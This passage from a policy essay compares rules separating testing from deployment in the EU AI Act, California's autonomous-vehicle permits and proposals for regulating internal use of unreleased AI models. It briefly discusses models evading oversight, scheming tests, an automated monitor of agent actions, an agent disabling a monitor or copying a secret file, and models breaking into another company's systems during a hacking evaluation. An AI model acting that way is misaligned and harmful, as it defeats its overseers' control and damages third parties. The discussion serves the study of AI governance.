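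Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check the system against the Act's requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, such a test doesn't count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, provided that the company meets all the conditions in Article 57 or Article 60. If the company skipped a condition and an employer was already using the software to choose staff, the company would have trouble denying that it had put the system into service.

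Article 60 lets companies test on their own. Suppose a company wants to try its ranking software at an insurer that is hiring. It first writes a plan covering the test's objectives, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring, and submits it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority hasn't replied within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval.

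The company then registers the test in an EU database under a unique number. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9* reproduces the list of information the company must enter and keep up to date, including that number and its contact details. Tests of police and border systems go into a section that the public can't see. A company based outside the EU also needs a legal representative in the EU.

The test may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months. The company can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority first. If the company files its plan on 1 March and the authority does not respond, it can start on 31 March and must stop by the end of September, or by the end of the following March if it extends the test.

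The Act doesn't cap the number of people in a test. The plan has to describe them, so the authority could object to a test on 100,000 applicants, but if it doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan is approved however many people it covers. Baidu's five and a half months of invited testing would have fitted within the basic time limit.

Before the test begins, the company must get the "freely-given informed consent" of its subjects, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* sets out. It must explain the test's nature and objectives and any inconvenience, and subjects may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Free consent is hard to ensure with job applicants, because someone who needs the job may be afraid to refuse. The insurer could deal with this by promising that a person would read the applications of those who refused,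 and by not telling the hiring manager who had refused.

Article 60 also requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. For the insurer, this mostly means that if the software ranks a good candidate last, somebody must be able to discover the error while the job is still open. Qualified staff must supervise the test, and the authority can inspect it without warning. The company must report serious incidents and suspend the test if it can't reduce the danger immediately.

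Oddly, the test needs permission when the release often doesn't. For most high-risk systems, the company checks its own compliance with the Act's requirements, and no official has to agree before it starts selling. So it needs approval to try the software on 50 applicants at one insurer, but not to sell the finished product to 500 employers. The difference is defensible, since nobody has yet shown that the unfinished version meets the requirements, but it gives a confident company a reason to skip the public test and go straight to market. An approval regime would avoid this as long as permission to test was easier to get than permission to release.

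Article 57 offers a more closely supervised route, the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests its system under a plan agreed with the authority and gets advice on how to comply. The authority won't fine a participant that follows the plan and the advice in good faith, but the participant must still pay for any damage it causes. The European Commission sets the detailed arrangements under Article 58. Article 59 lets participants reuse some personal data for systems that serve a substantial public interest.

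### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* widened the range of systems that companies can test in the real world, but didn't change the definition of real-world testing. Article 60 of the Act used to cover only the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit. It now also covers AI in products regulated under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, although other laws on testing those products still apply. The extended rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

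The amendments also simplified sandbox paperwork, so that a company testing on the public inside a sandbox includes its real-world testing plan in the sandbox plan. Member states got another year, until August 2027, to set up their sandboxes. The Commission's AI Office may open an EU-wide sandbox for certain systems that the office itself supervises.

A new Article 60a covers cars, aircraft, trains and other products in Section B of Annex I, which mostly follow their own safety laws. Each member state can decide whether to allow real-world tests of AI in these products. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, a state that does must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The company and the authority must agree on a testing plan, so the authority's silence presumably doesn't count as agreement.

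These frameworks must include most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent and the time limit, but not point (k), which requires that people can reverse the system's decisions. Lawmakers could hardly have kept that requirement for cars, since nobody can reverse a collision. But the EU has therefore dropped one of its best protections for outsiders in the tests most likely to injure them. The frameworks must still "ensure a high level of protection" of health and safety, and the details will depend on the member state.

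### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has regulated tests of driverless cars on public roads since 2014. The current rules date from April 2026. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines testing as operation on public roads by the manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to assess, demonstrate and validate what the driving system can do. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as any operation on public roads "outside of a testing program authorized by the department".

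California's car rules treat all operation on a public road as deployment unless the DMV has authorised it as a test. A manufacturer gains nothing by calling an unauthorised launch a test, because it would still need a permit. The AI laws discussed earlier take the opposite approach. Under SB 53, for example, a developer deploys a model only if it gives a third party access and no exception applies.

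An ordinary car goes through these stages:

| Stage | Who watches the car | Can the public ride? | What the manufacturer needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver in the driver's seat | Yes, but only free of charge | Tests in controlled conditions, a safety case, $5 million in cover for damages and a permit |
| Driverless testing | Remote staff | Yes, but only free of charge | 50,000 test miles with a driver and a second permit |
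| Driverless deployment | Remote staff | Yes, and other state rules govern paid robotaxi services | 50,000 driverless test miles, an updated safety case and a deployment permit |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review it. The 2026 rules allow autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds on the roads for the first time and set their test distance at 500,000 miles for each stage, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

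The mileage requirement is easy to check, but meeting it proves little about safety. Ten cars each driving 200 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 25 days. By the rule of thumb used earlier for AI requests, 50,000 miles without a crash would only show that the cars crash less than once in about 17,000 miles. American drivers have a fatal crash roughly once in 80 million miles. So the manufacturer has to argue in the safety case that the cars are safe, and the miles mainly ensure that it has some experience to draw on.

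The DMV doesn't approve each new version of the software. Manufacturers report the version number when they apply, so that officials can trace a fault. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) lists changes that require a manufacturer testing driverless vehicles to apply again, such as new areas, new types of road or a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher. Ordinary software updates aren't on the list, so engineers can repair the software without waiting for a review, as under the class permit described earlier. A law on AI models could copy this by requiring a new application when a test gives the model new tools or reaches a new group of people.

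Limits on payment help separate testing from business. A member of the public may ride in a test car only if the passenger pays nothing and the manufacturer receives no compensation for the ride, so a hotel can't pay for its guests. But the rules don't limit the number of free rides, so a wealthy company could run something close to a taxi service at its own expense. The DMV can restrict the size of a fleet, or where and in what weather it operates, when public safety requires it. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules didn't change the California Public Utilities Commission's own requirements for robotaxis.

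The ban on fares is older than the 2026 rules. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains an earlier version that also barred manufacturers from taking payment for carrying goods in test trucks. The current list of prohibitions omits this, so a truck developer can apparently earn money from freight while it drives its test miles. That seems sensible, because driving half a million miles with empty trailers would endanger other drivers just as much without delivering any goods. But it also means that only the permits, and no longer payment, distinguish a freight test from a freight business.

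### Uber's launch in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in 16 self-driving Volvo XC90s, according to the news site Inverse. Each car had an Uber employee in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Uber had no testing permit, although about 20 other companies did.

According to KQED's *Uber to State*, Uber argued that it didn't need a permit because its cars still required an operator and so didn't meet the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle. That definition covered cars capable of driving without a person's active control or monitoring. Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving project, also complained that the DMV didn't require permits for cars with Tesla's Autopilot, which steered and braked while the driver watched the road.

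The wording of the definition gave the argument some support, but accepting it would have made California's permits for tests with a driver almost pointless. A prototype needs someone watching it because it is unfinished, which is when the state wants to supervise it. The comparison with Tesla was better than it looked, as the DMV found out a few years later. Still, Tesla sold Autopilot as a feature for human drivers, while Uber was building a car to replace them.

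The DMV wrote to Uber on the day of the launch, ordering it to "cease the operations" until it had a permit, according to Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016). ITPro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco* (2016) reported that the DMV's chief counsel, Brian Soublet, threatened legal action unless Uber immediately agreed to stop and apply for a permit. Uber kept the cars on the road. A camera had filmed one of them running a red light on the first day, and Uber blamed its driver. The New York Times later reported that internal documents indicated the software was at fault.

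The DMV ended the dispute on 21 December without going to court. It moved to revoke the registrations of all 16 cars, saying it had issued them improperly because Uber hadn't marked the cars as test vehicles (Thanawala, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*, 2016). A car can't lawfully use public roads without a registration, whatever its software does. The DMV also invited Uber to apply for a permit (CapRadio, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*, 2016). Uber withdrew the cars a week after launching them and sent them to Arizona, which didn't require a permit. It returned to California with a testing permit in March 2017.

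No judge ruled on Uber's reading of the definition. The DMV won because it controlled the registrations Uber's cars needed, and it acted within a week. An AI regulator might have no similar power, since developers don't register their models. It would need the power to order a temporary halt while the two sides argued about whether the law applied.

Uber's argument would be very difficult to make under the current rules, which define an autonomous test vehicle without regard to whether a person monitors the car and can take over.

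### Tesla's "beta" software

In October 2020 Tesla began sending some customers a test version of software that could steer, turn and stop on city streets. It called the product Full Self-Driving beta. By the end of 2022 any owner in North America who had bought the option could use it. These customers drove their own cars, without the training that California requires of test drivers.

Tesla already had a California permit to test with its own drivers, but it didn't treat the customers' cars as part of that programme. Its lawyers told the DMV that the software was Level 2 driver assistance on the scale published by SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 2 the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. California's rules start at Level 3, where the system does all the driving under some conditions. Tesla also told the DMV that the finished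 city-streets feature would remain at Level 2. Meanwhile its chief executive, Elon Musk, was telling the public that Tesla's cars would soon drive themselves.

Tesla's position was stronger than Uber's because it told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay responsible for the driving, and it sold the software for use that way. Critics replied that telling customers to watch an unfinished self-driving system doesn't turn it into driver assistance, and that drivers tend to stop paying attention when a car usually drives well. Tesla made its position look worse by calling the software "beta", which meant it was warning customers to expect the mistakes of a test while denying that the cars were test vehicles in the legal sense.

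The DMV at first accepted the Level 2 classification. In January 2022 it told Tesla that it was reconsidering, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations. But the formal case it filed that July concerned advertising, and accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla responded that it had always told customers that the cars needed supervision, and that the DMV had known about the names for years.

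Federal regulators treated the software as a possible safety defect. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could, for example, drive straight through a junction from a turn-only lane, and it fixed them with an update over the internet. Tesla later replaced "beta" in the product's name with "Supervised".

In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had been misleading. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of the company's licences to make and sell cars in California, but the DMV first gave Tesla time to change its wording, and Tesla avoided the suspension by doing so. Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) links to a report of that outcome, headlined "Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing". After five years, Tesla had changed what it called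 the software, but there was still no ruling in the case on whether customers had been testing a self-driving car without a permit.

The 2026 rules give the DMV a better basis for deciding that question. They describe an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above, so a manufacturer's goals can count as well as the car's present abilities. Officials may rely on any relevant information, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* lists the manufacturer's own demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media stories as examples. A company that promises investors a driverless car may therefore find it harder to persuade the DMV that it is building driver assistance. A manufacturer could still argue that a design goal alone isn't enough, because another sentence in the definition refers to a vehicle that "is capable of operating"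 without a person's control or monitoring.

### Denying that the law applies

A company that offers a "research preview" admits that the law covers its model and claims only that it hasn't released the model yet. It still has to meet any conditions the law sets for testing, such as a cap on users or an end date. Uber and Tesla denied that the law covered their cars at all. If they were right, they needed no permit for testing or deployment and didn't have to file the reports required of permit holders.

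Tighter limits on testing don't prevent this second kind of evasion and may encourage it, because they give a company more to gain by staying outside the law's scope. This kind is also harder to investigate. An official can judge a supposed test by its plan, dates and list of users, but has to know what a product can do to decide whether it is covered. A company that denies being covered will probably also deny that it has to answer the official's questions.

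AI developers could make the same argument in several ways. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could report 9.9 × 10^25, or leave out the computation it used for practice tasks after the main training run. It could also describe a new model as an update to one that the authority had already approved.

Three features of the California disputes would help a drafter. The law could cover a model that the developer is building to exceed the threshold, as the 2026 car rules do with design goals. It could let officials use public evidence, such as a developer's announcements and published test scores. And it could require a developer near the threshold to obtain a ruling before giving any outsider access. Under Executive Order 14409, asking for a ruling is optional. A compulsory ruling would need a short deadline, or it would become a second approval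 process for companies that the legislature meant to leave alone.

### Consent and bystanders

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the system had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The employee in the driver's seat had been looking at a phone. California's rules might not have saved her, since they also allowed tests with one employee at the wheel, and Uber had a California permit by then. A consent form could not have protected her either, because she had never agreed to take part in a test.

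The EU's consent rules have the same gap. The Act defines a subject as a natural person "who participates in testing in real-world conditions". The job applicants in the earlier example probably participate, because the software assesses them, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of a test car doesn't participate in any ordinary sense. On that reading, the company needs the passenger's consent but not the pedestrian's, and the right to withdraw doesn't help someone who doesn't know a test is going on.

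A wider definition wouldn't solve the problem. A car crossing a busy district passes thousands of people, and if each could refuse, the test couldn't go ahead. Supporters of testing point out that people already accept risks from strangers on the road, including learner drivers, whose instructors don't ask pedestrians for permission. They add that delay also harms people if driverless cars turn out to be safer. These are good arguments for allowing some tests, but the comparison with learners is weaker for a large fleet, where one software fault can affect every car at once.

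Where individuals can't consent, a public body has to decide for them. In a partial precedent from medicine, the FDA allows some trials of emergency treatments on unconscious patients, but researchers must first consult the communities where the trial will take place and disclose their plans publicly. Those patients may benefit from the treatment, whereas a bystander gets nothing directly from a test, which is a reason to accept less risk on the bystander's behalf.

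A permit can also protect people whether or not they have agreed to the test. California requires a company to test its cars under controlled conditions before they go onto public roads, and to have $5 million in cover to pay for injuries. That amount is a weak point because it is the same for a company with ten test cars as for one with a thousand. An AI law could make the amount rise with the number of people a test might affect.

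Some bystanders to an AI test are easier to notify than pedestrians. If a tester lets a model handle refunds for a shop, the shop can tell each customer and offer a person instead. It can also correct a wrong refund the next day. A law could reasonably let developers run tests like that without prior permission, within limits on numbers and time. But if the model can act on strangers who won't be told, or do something nobody can reverse, such as sending out private medical records, the developer should need an official's permission before the test starts, not just the testers' consent.

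## Use of unreleased models inside the company

A developer can keep a new model away from customers, partners and volunteers and still use it all day. Suppose an engineer asks the model to repair the software behind one of the company's existing products, and the repair works. The request was both work and a test, because the company got a better product and learned that the model can repair software.

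The limits discussed so far don't help much with internal use of unreleased models. No outsider has access, so this use doesn't count as deployment under an access test. The company charges no fees, places no advertisements and has no outside testers to count. A purpose test is also weak, because AI research is the company's business and it can truthfully call most of its engineers' work research.

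A law that requires approval only for release may encourage developers to keep models in-house, because they would need permission to sell a model but not to use it themselves. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies already have commercial reasons to keep their best systems for internal use, above all the chance to automate the work of their own researchers before competitors can.

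### How much work the models do

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. LeMagIT reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) that Claude was writing 90 per cent of its own code by October, when the company filed papers for a stock market listing.

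AI research is less automated. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed an index of how much of the company's AI research its models do. Claude "leads" about 26 per cent of the work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading a task means roughly that the model does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises.

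A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), puts the share of Anthropic's internal AI research and development led by Claude at 26 per cent, up from under 1 per cent in February. By August, Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models investigated and graded them. These models may misjudge Claude's contribution, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact percentage.

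These figures combine released and unreleased versions of Claude, but an approval law would apply only to the unreleased ones. There is less evidence about those, though it is still fairly clear. In March 2026, a month before the restricted release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about working with that model. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller, but the staff were evidently using the model for their ordinary projects.

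Companies have also used other models internally before releasing them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Anthropic gave its staff several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Pistillo also cites a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, which found that in early 2026 companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

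### "Extensive" use in American law

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how far existing laws and bills cover a company's internal use of unreleased models. S.2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, requires anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" to join the federal evaluation programme and hand over code, data and weights on request. A company that trained a very large model only to automate its own research would arguably have to comply. But the bill's prohibition covers only deployment, which means letting the system out of the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper find that if the model never leaves, officials cannot use the prohibition to enforce the duty.

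The developer could also deny that research in its own offices is use in commerce. The bill therefore gives officials more power over a company that wants to sell its model than over one that only uses it internally.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must review those assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". They must also send officials confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

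Neither law defines "extensive". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long or how much the company uses the model, how closely it connects the model to other systems, or how far it relies on the results. These measures can conflict. If 3,000 employees use a model for one afternoon to tidy up their emails, the use is extensive by headcount. If five engineers let it manage the company's training runs for three months, the use is extensive by duration and reliance but not by headcount, and it is probably more dangerous.

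Some internal use would count as extensive on any reading. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described its most capable models as in extensive internal use for research and engineering. It is harder to say when use becomes extensive. A few engineers might try an early version and recommend it to colleagues, and within weeks the whole department is using it. The company may never make a decision that it would recognise as deployment. Engineers also keep changing the model during this period by training it further and connecting it to new tools.

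The word "extensive" is vague, and in an approval law it would separate lawful work from unlawful work. Before opening the model, an engineer would need to know whether use had become extensive since they last worked with it.

A court might read "deploy" broadly enough to cover internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts in April 2025 and found that in most of them the word could mean more than a public or commercial release. That reading is much harder to argue for in California now, because deployment under SB 53 requires a third party. Drafters who want a law to cover internal use should say so in the text.

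### "Own use" in European law

The EU's AI Act arguably covers internal use. It applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that a developer that gives its European staff an internal coding assistant has therefore put it into service. The Act does not cover testing and development before that point.

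General-purpose models are more complicated because the Act distinguishes a model from a system. A system is a model plus the components that let people use it, such as an interface and tools. The Act applies to a general-purpose model only once the developer has placed it on the market, and doesn't mention putting a model into service. On a quick reading, the Act therefore doesn't cover a model that never goes on sale.

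Recital 97 largely closes the gap. Recitals are introductory text that helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. A frontier model is of little use to engineers without tools and access to files, so nearly every model used inside a company is part of a system.

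Under the same recital, however, the duties on models don't apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that these aren't essential for supplying a product or service to anyone else and don't affect people's rights. A model that sorts old meeting notes would fall outside the Act, but it would be difficult to exclude one that writes most of the code behind a commercial chatbot. It is hard to believe that a model isn't essential when it writes 90 per cent of the code, even if the developer argues that people could write it by hand.

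The difficult case is a model that designs experiments for next year's model. No product depends on it yet, and the company may never sell the result, but it runs the experiments to develop a product it can sell.

A developer might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company specifically develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, so that a general-purpose model that writes code for products as well as experiments doesn't qualify because it has more than one purpose. Another recital contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented research", which suggests that work on a company's next commercial model isn't scientific research in the Act's sense.

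To separate scientific research from product research, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. In that regulation, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, training a small model to deceive in order to study deception would be scientific research, and making the company's chips run its models more efficiently would be product research.

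The analogy works well for small experiments but less well for large ones. As Pistillo acknowledges, some pure science is enormous. The Large Hadron Collider has no product, yet one paper from it lists about 3,000 authors. Purpose alone is not a better guide, because a company can publish a discovery about how models learn and then build its next product on that discovery.

Kwon and Casper also conclude that the research exemption is narrow and that most working internal models would fall under the Act. They cite Pistillo for much of the argument, so this isn't independent support, and Pistillo calls the whole question open. Even if this reading is right, "own use in the Union" may not cover use by engineers in San Francisco unless colleagues in Europe use what the model produces. The Act would also require the developer to assess the model's risks, but not to wait for permission to use it.

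### What the model does for the company

Kwon and Casper instead suggest basing legal duties on what the system does, whatever the company calls the activity. Duties could begin when the system does consequential work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards.

Reliance is the most useful of these signs. A tester uses the model's output to learn about the model and has little use for it afterwards, whereas an engineer at work wants the output itself. An official could therefore ask what the company would lose if it deleted everything the model had produced that week, apart from the test scores and notes. After a real test, it would lose almost nothing. If it would have to rebuild part of its product, it has been relying on the model.

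A functional test avoids the problem of mixed purposes. In one case that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster to investigate. In about two hours, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. The company no doubt learned something about Claude, but because it also relied on the result, the episode would count as use under a functional test, however much the company learned.

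That example also involved sensitive access. A model that can change live software or start training runs can do damage even when nobody relies on its work. Testers can usually give it a copy of the system instead. Anthropic has an automated monitor that checks the actions of its agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps with tools, before those actions take effect. According to IT之家, the monitor blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or at least 20,000 actions. Many may have been harmless mistakes.

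Reduced safeguards, the third sign, should not be enough on their own to start the duties, because the duties would then apply to some of the most important safety tests. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which they have trained to comply with any request. An employee could misuse such a model, but red-teamers also need one to find out what a model could do if somebody removed its safeguards. It would be better to treat reduced safeguards as a reason for stricter conditions when the company also relies on the model or gives it sensitive access.

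| Internal activity | Does the company rely on the output? | Sensitive access? | Reduced safeguards? | Sensible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff grade the model's repairs to old software, then discard them | No | No | No | Test |
| Red-teamers question a helpful-only version on an isolated machine | No | No | Yes | Test |
| The model repairs software that customers are using | Yes | Yes | No | Use |
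| The model writes practice problems for its successor | Yes | No | No | Use, though developers would call it research |
| A helpful-only version manages training runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Use, with the strictest conditions |

A functional test depends on what the company reports, and Kwon and Casper concede that regulators can't easily verify such reports. A large developer also has far too many tasks for anyone to classify one by one. Anthropic's index suggests a partial solution, because its categories of collaborating and leading come close to measuring reliance, and the company sorted a large sample of its work into them. But the company used its own models as graders and had no legal reason to prefer a low score, so a regulator would want its own sample and graders.

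### A cap on inference compute

Kwon and Casper mention an alternative in which the law limits the total inference compute that a developer can use on a model before approval. The developer could use the model for anything inside the company until it reached the limit, so nobody would have to classify each task. Kwon and Casper think this limit would be harder to game. It would also restrict how long a model could run before the developer met the law's security requirements.

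They don't propose a figure, but an example shows how a cap might work. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per token for each weight it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Suppose the cap is 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the 10^26 that many laws use as a threshold for training.

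Suppose the developer runs an evaluation of 100,000 tasks, at 100,000 tokens each. This takes 10^10 tokens and 2 × 10^21 operations, or 2 per cent of the cap. Then 2,000 engineers start using the model for their work, each running several agents at once and using 50 million tokens a day. Together they use 10^11 tokens and 2 × 10^22 operations a day, and reach the cap in five days.

The cap doesn't have to be exact, because ordinary staff use is so much larger than one evaluation. But a developer with many versions can reach the cap through testing alone. If the company makes 50 versions, as in the earlier example about the review queue, and runs the full evaluation once on each, it has no allowance left to check a surprising result. Giving every version its own allowance would allow the same evasion as serial outside tests, so the cap should cover a model and its later versions together,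 with an extra allowance for evaluations that the developer registers in advance.

A fixed cap also restricts some models more than others. With the same staff use, a model that needs ten times as many operations per token would reach the cap in half a day, while one that needs a tenth as many would take 50 days. Like a fixed training threshold, the cap would loosen as developers' methods improved, so the regulator would have to revise it.

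The more serious limitation is that computation measures how much a model runs but is a poor measure of what it does. An agent might need only ten thousand tokens to copy a secret file or disable a monitor. That uses 2 × 10^15 operations, far too few to stand out under a cap of 10^23. A cap therefore can't replace rules on sensitive access, which should apply from the first token. It is more useful for limiting a gradual shift from trying a model to depending on it, where no single request is alarming.

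### Training by trial and error

A developer would object that a cap also limits training. Much of a model's later training consists of practice on tasks, and every attempt is inference because the model has to run to produce it.

Suppose the developer has 500,000 practice tasks and the model makes 100 attempts at each, using 20,000 tokens per attempt. Those attempts take 10^12 tokens and 2 × 10^23 operations, twice the cap, before anyone has evaluated the finished model or used it for work. If the law counted all inference, the developer would have to stop halfway through this training, before it had a finished model to submit for approval.

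Raising the cap is the simplest response but a poor one, as the table shows. The figures for evaluations and staff use each assume that the developer devotes the whole allowance to that activity.

| Rule | Evaluations allowed | Days of staff use allowed | Can the practice training go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10^23 on all inference | 50 | 5 | No |
| Cap of 10^24 on all inference | 500 | 50 | Yes |
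| Cap of 10^23, with practice training counted separately | 50 | 5 | Yes |

A tenfold increase allows enough computation for training, but also about seven weeks of full use by the whole engineering staff. Counting the practice separately is better. The developer could add it to the computation that decides whether the model falls under the law, where 2 × 10^23 operations would be 0.2 per cent of a 10^26 threshold. Every operation would then count towards one total or the other, and the developer would gain little by leaving practice out of both.

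The law would then need to separate training from staff work, because the company could describe staff work as practice. It could let the model repair the company's live software, keep the repairs, and also use the results to adjust the weights. To prevent this, the law could treat inference as training only if the output stays inside the training system and the company uses it only to grade and adjust that model. The company could still have the model practise on copies of real jobs. If it kept the repairs, the computation would count towards the cap.

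Under that wording, a model that writes practice problems for its successor, or grades the successor's answers, would count as being at work. The justification is that an unapproved model with a hidden fault could pass the fault on through this work. Many researchers would still find the result perverse, since they consider this a normal part of training. A legislature that found it too strict could give such work a separate allowance instead of exempting it entirely.

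### The case that this would regulate research itself

Developers can make a strong argument against regulating internal use. If Claude collaborates on more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research, a rule on using unapproved models in research would affect almost everything the researchers do. Legislators who meant to regulate products would end up supervising experiments. Kwon and Casper, who favour more oversight, accept part of this argument, warning that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

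Some of that research is about safety. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress as a share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two people working for about a week closed 23 per cent of the gap. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size commercial models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Even so, a developer could reasonably argue that a ban on internal use would slow safety research.

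Trade secrets are another concern, because an official who wants to know what a model does inside a company has to learn how the company does its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. That is plausible and a good reason for confidentiality, but it doesn't justify keeping the details from a regulator, since METR itself saw the evidence and kept it private.

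In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company in that position will resist any rule that leaves its new model idle for a month, particularly if competitors abroad don't have to wait.

The argument is weaker than it seems, however, because a rule on unapproved models leaves the approved ones available. While the new model waited for approval, researchers could go on using the previous one. They would lose only the difference between the two, and METR estimates that the internal lead is about two months. Anthropic has made a rough measurement of the effect of a longer gap. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and had various models suggest a better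 next step. Its best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Having to use the older model would be a real loss, but it would be far from a halt to research. Most safety work could also continue with a slightly weaker assistant.

People inside the companies also disagree about whether their research should be off limits to governments. According to Rep. George Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. The signers can hardly think governments should never intervene in research. But they asked for an international effort, which would answer the complaint about competitors, and a national approval law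 can't supply one.

Kwon and Casper argue that overseeing internal use needn't create new burdens, because it would only extend to internal systems the precautions that developers already take with external ones. Their argument is reasonable for duties such as security and risk assessment, which developers can carry out alongside their research. It is less convincing for approval, because waiting for permission interrupts the research.

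Some proposals would regulate internal use without making companies wait to use a model. The advocacy group ARI published one in October that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The SAFE AI Act would go much further by having government evaluators test models before internal deployment.

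A rule between these could allow internal work under the cap without permission, as long as the developer meets conditions set in advance. Stix and colleagues recommend several suitable conditions. Before staff begin using a model, the company would test whether it is scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The company would also set each employee's level of access according to need, and put a named team and a separate board in charge of internal use. Stix and colleagues wrote these recommendations for companies to adopt voluntarily, but a legislature could make them conditions for any use of an unapproved model. The developer would then need an official's permission only to go beyond the cap, or to give the model control over live systems or the training of its successor.

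## Tests that can cause harm themselves

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an evaluation that would count as testing under almost every definition discussed so far. Its staff ran it on the company's own computers to find out how well its models could hack. No customer had access to the models, nobody paid, and no product depended on the results. During the test, the models broke into another company's systems. A law that only separates testing from release would let a developer run that test without prior permission.

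### The break-in at Hugging Face

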